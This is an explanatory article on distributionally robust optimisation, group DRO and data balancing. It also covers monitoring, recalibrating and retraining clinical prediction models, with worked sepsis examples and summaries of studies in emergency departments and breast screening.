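Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses no data from the deployment setting, so developers must choose in advance which changes the model should withstand. For example, they might want a sepsis model to stay accurate if the hospital admits more surgical patients or a new laboratory analyser gives slightly different readings.

Advocates value DRO for its guarantee. If the shift at deployment is one the developers allowed for, the model's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss they calculated, apart from error due to limited training data. The model also stays fixed, so a hospital can test the exact model it will use.

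In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Older methods either minimised the average cost under a single assumed distribution, which could be wrong, or prepared for the worst possible outcome, which was often too cautious. DRO minimises the average cost under the worst distribution in a chosen set.

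### The objective and a worked example

DRO solves

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

where 𝒬 is the ambiguity set. For each model f, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution Q in the set that gives f the highest expected loss. Training then looks for the model whose highest loss is lowest. If the set contains only the training distribution, this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

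In a hypothetical hospital, 95% of patients belong to a large group and 5% to a small one. The developers have two candidate models, and each model's loss is the same for every patient within a group.

| | Loss in the large group | Loss in the small group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.140 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.205 |

ERM picks model A because its average loss is lower. If the small group grows to 40% of patients, however, model A's average loss triples to 0.42, while model B's rises only to 0.24. The two models tie when the small group makes up about 14% of patients. The better choice therefore depends on how much the mix of patients might change, which developers specify through the ambiguity set.

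### Three ways to limit the adversary

Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those values, so the sets included many implausible ones. Since about 2013, researchers have more often used sets of all distributions within some distance, or radius, of the training data. The choice of distance determines which distributions the adversary can choose from.

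With the chi-squared divergence, the adversary can give some patients more weight and others less. Let w be the weight a patient receives relative to the training data, so that w averages 1. The limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big] \le \rho$$

where P is the training distribution and ρ is the radius. Writing ℓ̄ for the mean loss, the adversary's gain from reweighting is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)(\ell-\bar\ell)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big]}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

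The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches this limit by raising each patient's weight in proportion to how far their loss exceeds the mean. That works as long as no weight has to go below zero, which is why the result holds exactly only for a small radius:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

Chi-squared DRO therefore penalises models whose losses vary a lot between patients. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) points out that the DRO problem is convex whenever the original loss is, whereas adding the variance to the loss directly usually makes the optimisation problem non-convex and therefore hard to solve.

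In the two-group example, the variance of the loss is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.0304 for model A and 0.000475 for model B. The formula gives these worst cases:

| Radius ρ | Small group's share in the worst case | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 5% | 0.140 | 0.205 | A |
| 0.01 | 7.2% | 0.157 | 0.207 | A |
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 0.227 | 0.216 | B |
| 19 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.300 | B |

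A small radius does not change the decision, because the adversary cannot push the small group past the 14% at which the models tie.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is easier to interpret. *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2020) defines it as the average loss beyond a chosen quantile, which is the average over the worst-off share α of cases. This is the same as letting the adversary multiply any patient's weight by up to 1/α. When α is 50%, model A has a CVaR of 0.18 and model B 0.21, so A is better by this measure. When α is 10%, half of the worst-off patients come from the small group, and B is better because its CVaR is 0.25 and A's is 0.50.

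Neither method protects against patients unlike any in the training data, because both only reweight existing records. For example, if a new analyser reports lactate values higher than any the old one produced, no reweighting of the old records will reproduce them.

Wasserstein distance covers changes like this by letting the adversary move data points. It measures the smallest average distance that the data must move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of r, the adversary can shift every patient's values slightly or a few patients' values a lot. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, show that

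$$\text{worst-case loss} \le \bar\ell + r \times \text{Lip}(\ell)$$

where Lip(ℓ), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the model's loss can change as a data point moves.

This worst case depends on how much each model's loss can change with distance, as well as on the group losses. Suppose model A's loss can change by up to 2 per unit of distance and model B's by up to 0.5. At a radius of 0.02, the upper limits on the worst-case loss are 0.18 for A and 0.215 for B, which favours A. At 0.1 they are 0.34 and 0.255, which favours B. The developers must also decide what counts as a unit of distance, such as whether one extra unit of lactate is as large a change as ten years of age, and there is no obvious way to settle this from patient records.

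Some familiar techniques are versions of Wasserstein DRO. If the adversary can move every point by at most a fixed amount, DRO becomes adversarial training, which protects image classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs. For linear regression with squared error, DRO is equivalent to penalising large weights if the adversary can move the inputs but not the outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues note that many common penalties have a similar interpretation, so a penalised regression like Epic's first sepsis model may already have a little of this robustness.

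### Group DRO

A chi-squared or CVaR adversary can put extra weight on any collection of badly predicted patients, even one that no hospital would ever see. Group DRO limits the adversary to changing the mix of groups that the developers have named. Since an average cannot exceed its largest component, the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

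Here P<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of patients in group g. Model A's worst-group loss is 0.9 and model B's is 0.3, so group DRO picks B. B's average loss will stay at or below 0.3 for any mix of the two groups, provided that each P<sub>g</sub> stays the same.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, give a clinical reason to want this protection. Doctors order different combinations of tests for different patients, and these habits change over time. If each combination defines a group, the group sizes in the training data reflect past practice and may poorly predict future group sizes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses group DRO, to train language models to reason, and groups the training prompts by difficulty so that common, easy ones do not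 dominate.

The standard training algorithm comes from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It keeps a weight q<sub>g</sub> for every group and repeats these steps:

1. Take a training example from some group g and compute its loss.
2. Multiply q<sub>g</sub> by exp(η<sub>q</sub> × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
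3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by q<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose the two groups start with equal weights, the current model has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 0.9 on the small one, and the step size η<sub>q</sub> is 1. After one update for each group, the small group's weight is 0.69. After another, it is 0.83, and it keeps growing until the model improves on that group. In practice the step size is much smaller. An earlier version of the algorithm put all the weight on whichever group was currently worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found that this could make training unstable. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, and they prove that it converges when the loss is convex.

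### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the correct answer. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words without comparing the sentences. Each combination of the irrelevant feature and the correct answer formed a group.

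The first attempt to raise worst-group accuracy with group DRO mostly failed. ERM classified 97.3% of Waterbirds test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in the worst group, which group DRO raised to 76.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods, and on MultiNLI group DRO raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4%.

The networks had enough parameters to fit almost every training example, including those from rare groups. Once the loss was near zero in every group, group DRO had almost nothing left to correct. The networks generalised to new images from the common groups, but had largely memorised the training examples from the rare groups.

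Regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, changed this. Sagawa and colleagues increased the usual penalty on large weights 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. Lowering the training loss on one group now meant raising it on another. ERM fitted the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%. The heavier penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did, and group DRO then reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

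The models still overfit rare groups more. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where n<sub>g</sub> is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C at 2, the adjustment is 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

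Comparing methods at the same regularisation strength is unfair to ERM, which did better with weaker regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method separately. Their comparison included upweighting, which samples every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
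|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These are large gains for the rare groups, though average performance falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The gains depend on someone having identified the misleading feature and labelled it throughout the training data.

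### Training without group labels

Developers often cannot name the groups or lack the data to tell who belongs to which. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses chi-squared DRO here. If a group makes up a share α of the data, a large enough radius lets the adversary put all the weight on that group. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the group's loss, even if nobody knows who is in the group.

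Hashimoto and colleagues prove this for a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 361 for a group of 5%. This is larger than necessary, because a radius of 1/α − 1, or 19, already lets the adversary put all the weight on any 5% of patients. At 361, it can put all the weight on as few as one patient in 362. A guarantee for unknown groups therefore has to cover an enormous number of groups, most of them meaningless.

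To train the model, they use an equivalent form of the objective:

$$\min_{f,\,\eta}\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta$$

C is a constant that grows with the radius, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Only cases with a loss above the threshold η affect the model, and those with higher losses count more. In practice, developers can tune η like any other hyperparameter.

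Their main experiment studied a text autocomplete system that loses users when it serves them badly. They trained models on 366,361 tweets with varying proportions of African-American English and Standard American English, then asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets with help from one of the models. They used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of that group who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction in the majority group fell slightly.

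Hashimoto and colleagues also acknowledge a serious weakness in DRO, which may treat wrongly labelled examples as a neglected minority because they have a high loss however good the model is. This could matter a great deal for sepsis, where the labels are in dispute. The researchers advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions about fairness, such as loans or admissions, partly because the groups it protects may not be the ones that need protection.

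### Does simple balancing do as well?

If the problem is that some groups are rare, developers could make the groups equal in size. In the two-group example, equal weights give model A an average loss of 0.50 and model B 0.25, so developers would again choose B. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021) tested this approach on the three datasets above and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. They either sampled the groups equally often or discarded data until every group was the size of the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method.

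| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding data | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Discarding data is also about seven times faster. On Waterbirds it leaves only 224 training images, yet gives the best result in the table. ERM also does far better here than in the original experiments. It scores 85.5% on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues reported 63.7%. Much of group DRO's original advantage therefore seems to have come from how the researchers tuned ERM.

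*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation. Some classifiers place their boundary according to the most extreme training examples. When extreme values are fairly common, the larger group supplies more of them and pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. Discarding data from the larger group removes this imbalance.

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the best balancing method by 8.4 points. The misleading clue in this dataset, negation words, is minor because it appears in only about 7% of the training pairs, and the model still needs plenty of data to learn the task. Cutting the six groups to equal size leaves less than 5% of the pairs, whereas group DRO keeps all the data and gives a group more weight only while its loss is high. Idrissi and colleagues accept that group DRO may be the better choice in such cases.

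Balancing also has a theoretical limitation, because it sets the weights by group size, although a small group may be easy to predict and a large one hard. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as DRO, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. When the loss is not convex, as with neural networks, they construct a case in which no fixed weights give the same model as DRO.

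Both approaches need group labels, at least to choose the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 14.9 points and discarding data lost 10.4. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* and found a partial remedy. Choosing settings by accuracy on the worst-predicted outcome class requires no group labels, and it lost less than two points on average.

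Without group labels, group DRO can only treat the outcome classes as groups. This averaged 64.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 64.3% for resampling the classes and 59.9% for ERM. CVaR, which was designed for unknown groups, scored 57.8%, below ERM. The algorithms helped mostly when a misleading feature or a rare outcome caused the problem. They helped little when a type of input was merely rare, and not at all when it was missing from the training data.

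Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, so a larger share of their positive predictions were wrong. In a hospital, this could cause more false alarms.

### What the choice of groups leaves out

Group DRO compares groups by their raw loss, but some groups are harder to predict. In a variation on the example, suppose the small group's records contain so little information that no model can get that group's loss below 0.88. Model A still has losses of 0.1 on the large group and 0.9 on the small one, and a new model, C, has losses of 0.4 and 0.88. Group DRO picks C, quadrupling the large group's loss to reduce the small group's by 0.02.

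Konti and colleagues solve this by minimising the worst excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. If the large group's lowest achievable loss is 0.1, then model A's worst excess is 0.02 and model C's is 0.30, so the method picks A. The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so they estimate it by training separate models for each group and testing them on held-out patients. They then lower the estimate to allow for sampling error, because too high an estimate would understate how much a group's loss could be reduced.

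Group DRO also assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest Waterbirds group, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods fell noticeably. One method that had done very well on the original data lost about 35 points. The paper proposes an ambiguity set that allows for changes within groups as well as between them.

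Widening the ambiguity set can make a model too cautious to be useful. However, if developers divide patients into four groups by lactate level and outcome, the earlier hypothetical sepsis protocol, which halved the risk of patients with high lactate, changes only the sizes of the groups. The ambiguity set therefore includes this change, and group DRO offers protection against a concept shift that developers could not detect from unlabelled data.

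But the same set includes hospitals where lactate is unrelated to sepsis, and others where high lactate means a lower risk. If lactate is the model's only input, group DRO will predict a 50% risk for everyone, because any other prediction would raise the loss of one of the four groups. This model meets the guarantee but is useless. If other inputs distinguished septic patients at either lactate level, the model could rely on those instead, as the Waterbirds models learned to rely on the bird. Its probabilities would still need recalibration, because the objective doesn't account for how common sepsis is.

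### Coverage against conservatism

A larger ambiguity set is more likely to include the real deployment distribution, but it also forces the model to prepare for more changes that never happen. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, express this trade-off in a bound on the model's excess loss in deployment, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable there. For Wasserstein DRO with radius r,

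$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; L \min_{P \in B_r(P_S)} W(P, P_T) \;+\; \Lambda_r \;+\; (J_S - J_T) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

P<sub>S</sub> and P<sub>T</sub> are the source and target distributions, W is the Wasserstein distance, and B<sub>r</sub>(P<sub>S</sub>) is the set of distributions within r of the source. L is a limit on how fast any candidate model's loss can change as the data move.

The first term measures coverage, the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set, and it reaches zero once the set includes the target. Λ<sub>r</sub> measures conservatism. For the model that is best on the source data, it is the gap between the worst-case loss within the set and the ordinary loss, so it grows with r. J<sub>S</sub> and J<sub>T</sub> are the lowest achievable losses on the source and the target, which no training method can change. The sampling error shrinks in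 proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases.

ERM has a radius of zero, so the conservatism term disappears and the coverage term is L × W(P<sub>S</sub>, P<sub>T</sub>), the full effect of the shift. Earlier bounds for DRO only got worse as the radius grew, so they showed no benefit from robustness. This bound includes the benefit, because a larger radius reduces the coverage term.

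The bound does not show that DRO will beat ERM. Li and colleagues give a simple example where the two methods choose the same model for any radius below 1, and so perform identically after every shift. If the data move a distance d, the coverage and conservatism terms add up to d when the radius r is smaller than d, and to r when it is larger. The ERM bound is d, so the DRO bound is never lower. More generally, the bound favours DRO only if the best source model's loss grows more slowly than L allows, because otherwise the conservatism term cancels the gain in coverage.

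Li and colleagues also compare DRO with robust satisficing, a newer method in which developers set an acceptable loss and then minimise how quickly the loss can rise above it as the data change. DRO has the better bound when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction, because they can set the radius to that size. Robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but badly underestimate the size. Developers have no principled way to choose the radius or the acceptable loss from the training data alone.

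Much of the theory of DRO avoids this difficulty by addressing a different problem, which is that a limited sample can misrepresent its own source. Li and colleagues point out that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. A shrinking radius makes sense for that problem, since a larger sample misrepresents its source less. It protects against overfitting, but collecting more records does not make a change in the hospital's patients any smaller. A few recent results allow a fixed radius.

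In the two-group example, with 10,000 records and a chi-squared radius of 1/n, the adversary can raise the small group's share only from 5% to 5.2%, and DRO picks the same model as ERM. If the developers think the share could reach 16%, they need a radius of about 0.25, however many records they have.

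## The case for ordinary training with monitoring and labelled updates

Test-time adaptation depends on an assumption about the shift, and DRO on the choice of ambiguity set. Many clinical prediction researchers prefer to train a model in the ordinary way, compare its predictions with patients' outcomes once these are known, and correct it when the two diverge. Outcomes often arrive soon enough for this. An emergency department usually knows within a day whether it admitted a patient, and 30-day readmission is known a month after discharge.

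With a few outcomes, developers can answer questions that they could not answer with any number of unlabelled inputs. In the earlier hypothetical hospital, the share of patients with high lactate rose from 20% to 30%, which could have been covariate shift or label shift. Among the next 200 patients, covariate shift would produce roughly 21 to 41 cases of sepsis and label shift 49 to 75, so counting the cases would almost certainly show which had happened.

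Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, used a 2015 national survey of US high-school students to build a model that estimates from 14 answers whether a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year. By 2017 the answers had shifted towards higher risk, which raised the average prediction by 0.4 percentage points, but reported attempts had fallen by 1.2 points, to 7.4%. Adjusting the model to a prevalence estimated from the answers alone would probably have pushed its predictions further in the wrong direction.

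### The ladder of updates

Researchers arrange the possible corrections as a ladder, starting with the simplest. The lower rungs use logistic recalibration, which adjusts the old model's predicted risk p without changing the model itself:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Changing only the intercept means keeping the slope b at 1 and estimating the intercept a from recent outcomes. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and corrects risks that are too high or too low overall. Estimating b as well corrects risks that are too extreme (b below 1) or not extreme enough (b above 1). Refitting re-estimates every coefficient. Extending the model adds new inputs, as the developers of QRISK, a British model of heart disease and stroke, did between its second and third versions. They also update it every year, according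 to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied three of these updates to a poorly calibrated model of complications after lung surgery, using data on Chinese patients. The published coefficients imply a = −0.65 when only the intercept changes, and a = −0.11 with b = 1.34 when the slope changes too. A patient with an original risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Changing both the intercept and the slope gives −0.11 + 1.34 × (−2.20) = −3.06, which is a risk of 4.5%.

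| Original risk | New intercept | New intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 47.3% |

Refitting changed the model more drastically. Open-chest surgery raised the predicted risk in the original model (coefficient 0.497) but lowered it in the refitted one (coefficient −0.917). The reversal might reflect a real difference in which patients have open surgery, or chance. The AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703.

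Calculating the new intercept from the change in prevalence, without individual outcomes, works under label shift but not if the inputs stay the same and everyone's odds change. Suppose every patient's odds halve in the original sepsis hospital, where 20% of patients have a risk of 40% and the rest have a risk of 5%. The correct risks are now 25% and 2.6%, and prevalence falls from 12% to 7.1%. The prevalence formula multiplies the odds by 0.56 instead of 0.5, which gives the high-risk patients a risk of 27% instead of 25%. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) shows that this error grows as the predicted risks become more spread out, so it is worse for models that discriminate well. Fitting the intercept to each patient's prediction and outcome avoids the error.

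Recalibration is also limited because it gives the same new risk to every patient who had the same old one. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk both for patients with high lactate and for patients with very low blood pressure, and a new treatment halves the risk only for those with high lactate. Recalibration cannot lower the first group's predictions without also lowering the second's. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) develops a set of tests that separates this kind of error, which requires revising the model, from errors that a new intercept, slope or flexible curve can correct.

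### Choosing an update and checking it

Refitting can correct more kinds of error than recalibration can, but it needs more data. Ma and colleagues measured this trade-off by updating their 2015 model for each of the four later surveys, using 250 to 4,000 labelled records. They repeated each update 50 times and tested it on students from other sampling units. Without an update, the model's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the number of attempts in three of the four surveys.

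A sample of 250 records typically contained only 19 to 27 attempts. Refitting on so few lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 and did worse than changing the intercept in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Ma and colleagues defined close calibration as an intercept within 0.10 of zero and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10. The next table shows how often each update achieved this with 1,000 records.

| Survey | Typical number of attempts | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitting |
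|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 101 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 114 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 103 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 records, changing the intercept succeeded in at least 92% of repetitions. In 2021 the old model was already well calibrated, so updating it mainly added noise. The slope had stayed close to 1 in every survey, which favoured the simplest update. The results might have differed if the effects of individual risk factors had changed more.

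Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, proposed a procedure for making this choice. It uses recent labelled cases to compare several options, from leaving the model alone to refitting it. It allows for the uncertainty from the limited number of cases and recommends the simplest option that performs about as well as the more complex ones. The procedure works for both regression and machine-learning models.

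In simulations, the procedure generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, and either no update or a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients had changed. It recommended a new intercept when the outcome rate changed, and refitting when the links between inputs and outcome changed. These updates calibrated the models at least as well as more complex updates did. In tests on two models for US veterans' hospitals, however, small samples led it to choose updates that later performance suggested were too simple.

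Monitoring can determine when to run the procedure. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes the same group's later study of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the monitored model needed one refit and two recalibrations, and ended up better calibrated than a model refitted every year.

No single kind of update works best everywhere. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) compared three kinds of update for a model that predicts death from COVID-19. At the second evaluation, the original model ranked patients better than the refitted and Bayesian versions did, and in the final period it had the best calibration intercept.

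Because an update can make a model worse, developers need to test it on cases they did not use to fit it. On its training data, an ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, however badly it fits. Ebrahim and colleagues recommend splitting the recent cases in half at random, choosing and fitting the update on one half, and testing it on the other. The hospital can do this before using the new version in patient care.

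They also give a formula for how many cases it takes to detect an error of size δ in the average predicted risk, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \ge \frac{7.85 \times \text{average of } p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

In the sepsis hospital, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.086. If the model predicts sepsis in 12% of patients and the true rate is 8%, about 420 outcomes are enough to detect the error. If the true rate is 10%, it takes about 1,690.

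### Retraining in emergency departments

Predicting hospital admission suits this approach well because outcomes are plentiful and known quickly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 in chronological order. They left one version unchanged and retrained the others every three or six months on all the data so far.

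Each patient's predicted risk contributes to a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. The fixed model's forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, when the hospital admitted about 62 patients a day. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months reduced it to 4.5, but the difference between the two was not significant. The fixed model's mean AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.875, higher than the 0.860 it had scored on the 2016–2017 data, so it gave little indication that the bed forecasts were worse. The retrained models reached about 0.89, though part of the gain may come from having more training data rather than newer data. Their bed forecasts also got worse over time, perhaps because data reflecting recent changes were a small part of a growing training set.

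*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a second study from largely the same team, tested more schedules. The team used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital, training on the first year and simulating the next five.

| Retraining schedule | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
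| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

By 2024 the fixed model's forecast was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, up from 2.7 in 2019, mostly because it underestimated admissions among higher-risk children. The error of the model retrained weekly fell from 2.5 to 1.8 over the same period. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as weekly retraining but more than twice the bed error. A full retraining run took about five minutes on the hospital's computers, so computation was not a serious obstacle.

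Neither study tested recalibration alone, which might have corrected much of the bed error with less effort. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies it compared.

Monitoring sometimes reveals a problem that retraining may not solve. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. At first, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to about 136, because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was only about 22.

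### Resetting a threshold in breast screening

Breast screening has a much longer wait for outcomes. Women in Britain attend every three years, so it can take more than three years to learn whether a scan that looked normal missed a cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system at two London screening services, covering 12 sites and 9,266 women. The system ran silently, without affecting anyone's care. It would have recalled women for further tests if their cancer score passed a threshold that the researchers had set using scans from about 2016.

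After two weeks they compared the system's recall rate with that of the first human reader. They wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the reader did. Its recall rate was far above that limit at both services, so they raised the threshold.

| | System, before | Human reader, before | System, after | Human reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
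| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The change brought service 1 to the limit but left service 2 well above it. Raising a threshold has the same effect on decisions as lowering the intercept, since neither changes the ranking. The system ranked cases equally well in the older data and the new deployment, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to newer scanners. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of cases had changed.

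Recall rates are available long before outcomes, but they are a weaker guide. If cancer had become more common, the system would have been right to recall more women, and raising the threshold would have made it miss some cancers. The human readers gave some protection against this mistake, because a real increase should have raised their recall rate too. A service that replaced its readers with the system would lose that check. The deployment found only 73 cancers, too few to measure precisely how the new threshold affected detection.

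### Pretraining on health records

Developers can also reduce the need for updates by starting with a model that loses less accuracy as conditions change. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained neural networks on patient histories from Stanford's hospitals. Each history is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures, and the networks learned to predict the next day's codes from the earlier ones, which requires no outcome labels. The researchers then froze the networks and trained logistic regressions on their summaries of each patient, using labelled outcomes from 2009 to 2012. They compared these models with logistic regressions trained on features built directly from the codes.

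They tested both on patients admitted up to 2021. On the tasks where accuracy declined, the pretrained model's AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for the ordinary one. For intensive care admission, the declines were 3.3% and 8.0%. For 30-day readmission, however, the pretrained model declined more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%. Its calibration was sometimes better and sometimes worse, so it could still need labelled updates.

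In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the number of patients used for pretraining from 36,000 to 1.8 million. Larger sets generally improved the ranking of the transformer, one of the two network designs they tested. But the larger sets also included more recent years, so newer data may explain some of the improvement.

### Problems with outcome data

Updating is slow when outcomes are rare, because a model fitted only to recent patients may have too few cases to learn from. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, studied cardiac arrest in the 90 days after patients left hospital following a heart attack. Only 351 of 166,394 Swedish patients had one. They kept the older patients in the data but gave more weight to those who resembled recent ones. This helped when recent data were scarce and only part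 of the patient mix had changed, with a calibration slope of 0.98. When there were enough recent data, using them alone worked slightly better. The method corrects only for covariate shift, so recent outcomes are still needed if the risks themselves have changed.

Small hospitals face the same shortage of cases even when the outcome is common, and some vendors' licences forbid customers from recalibrating a model. Davis and colleagues suggest that hospitals could pool their monitoring and updating. Pooling provides more cases, but it can hide a problem that affects only one hospital.

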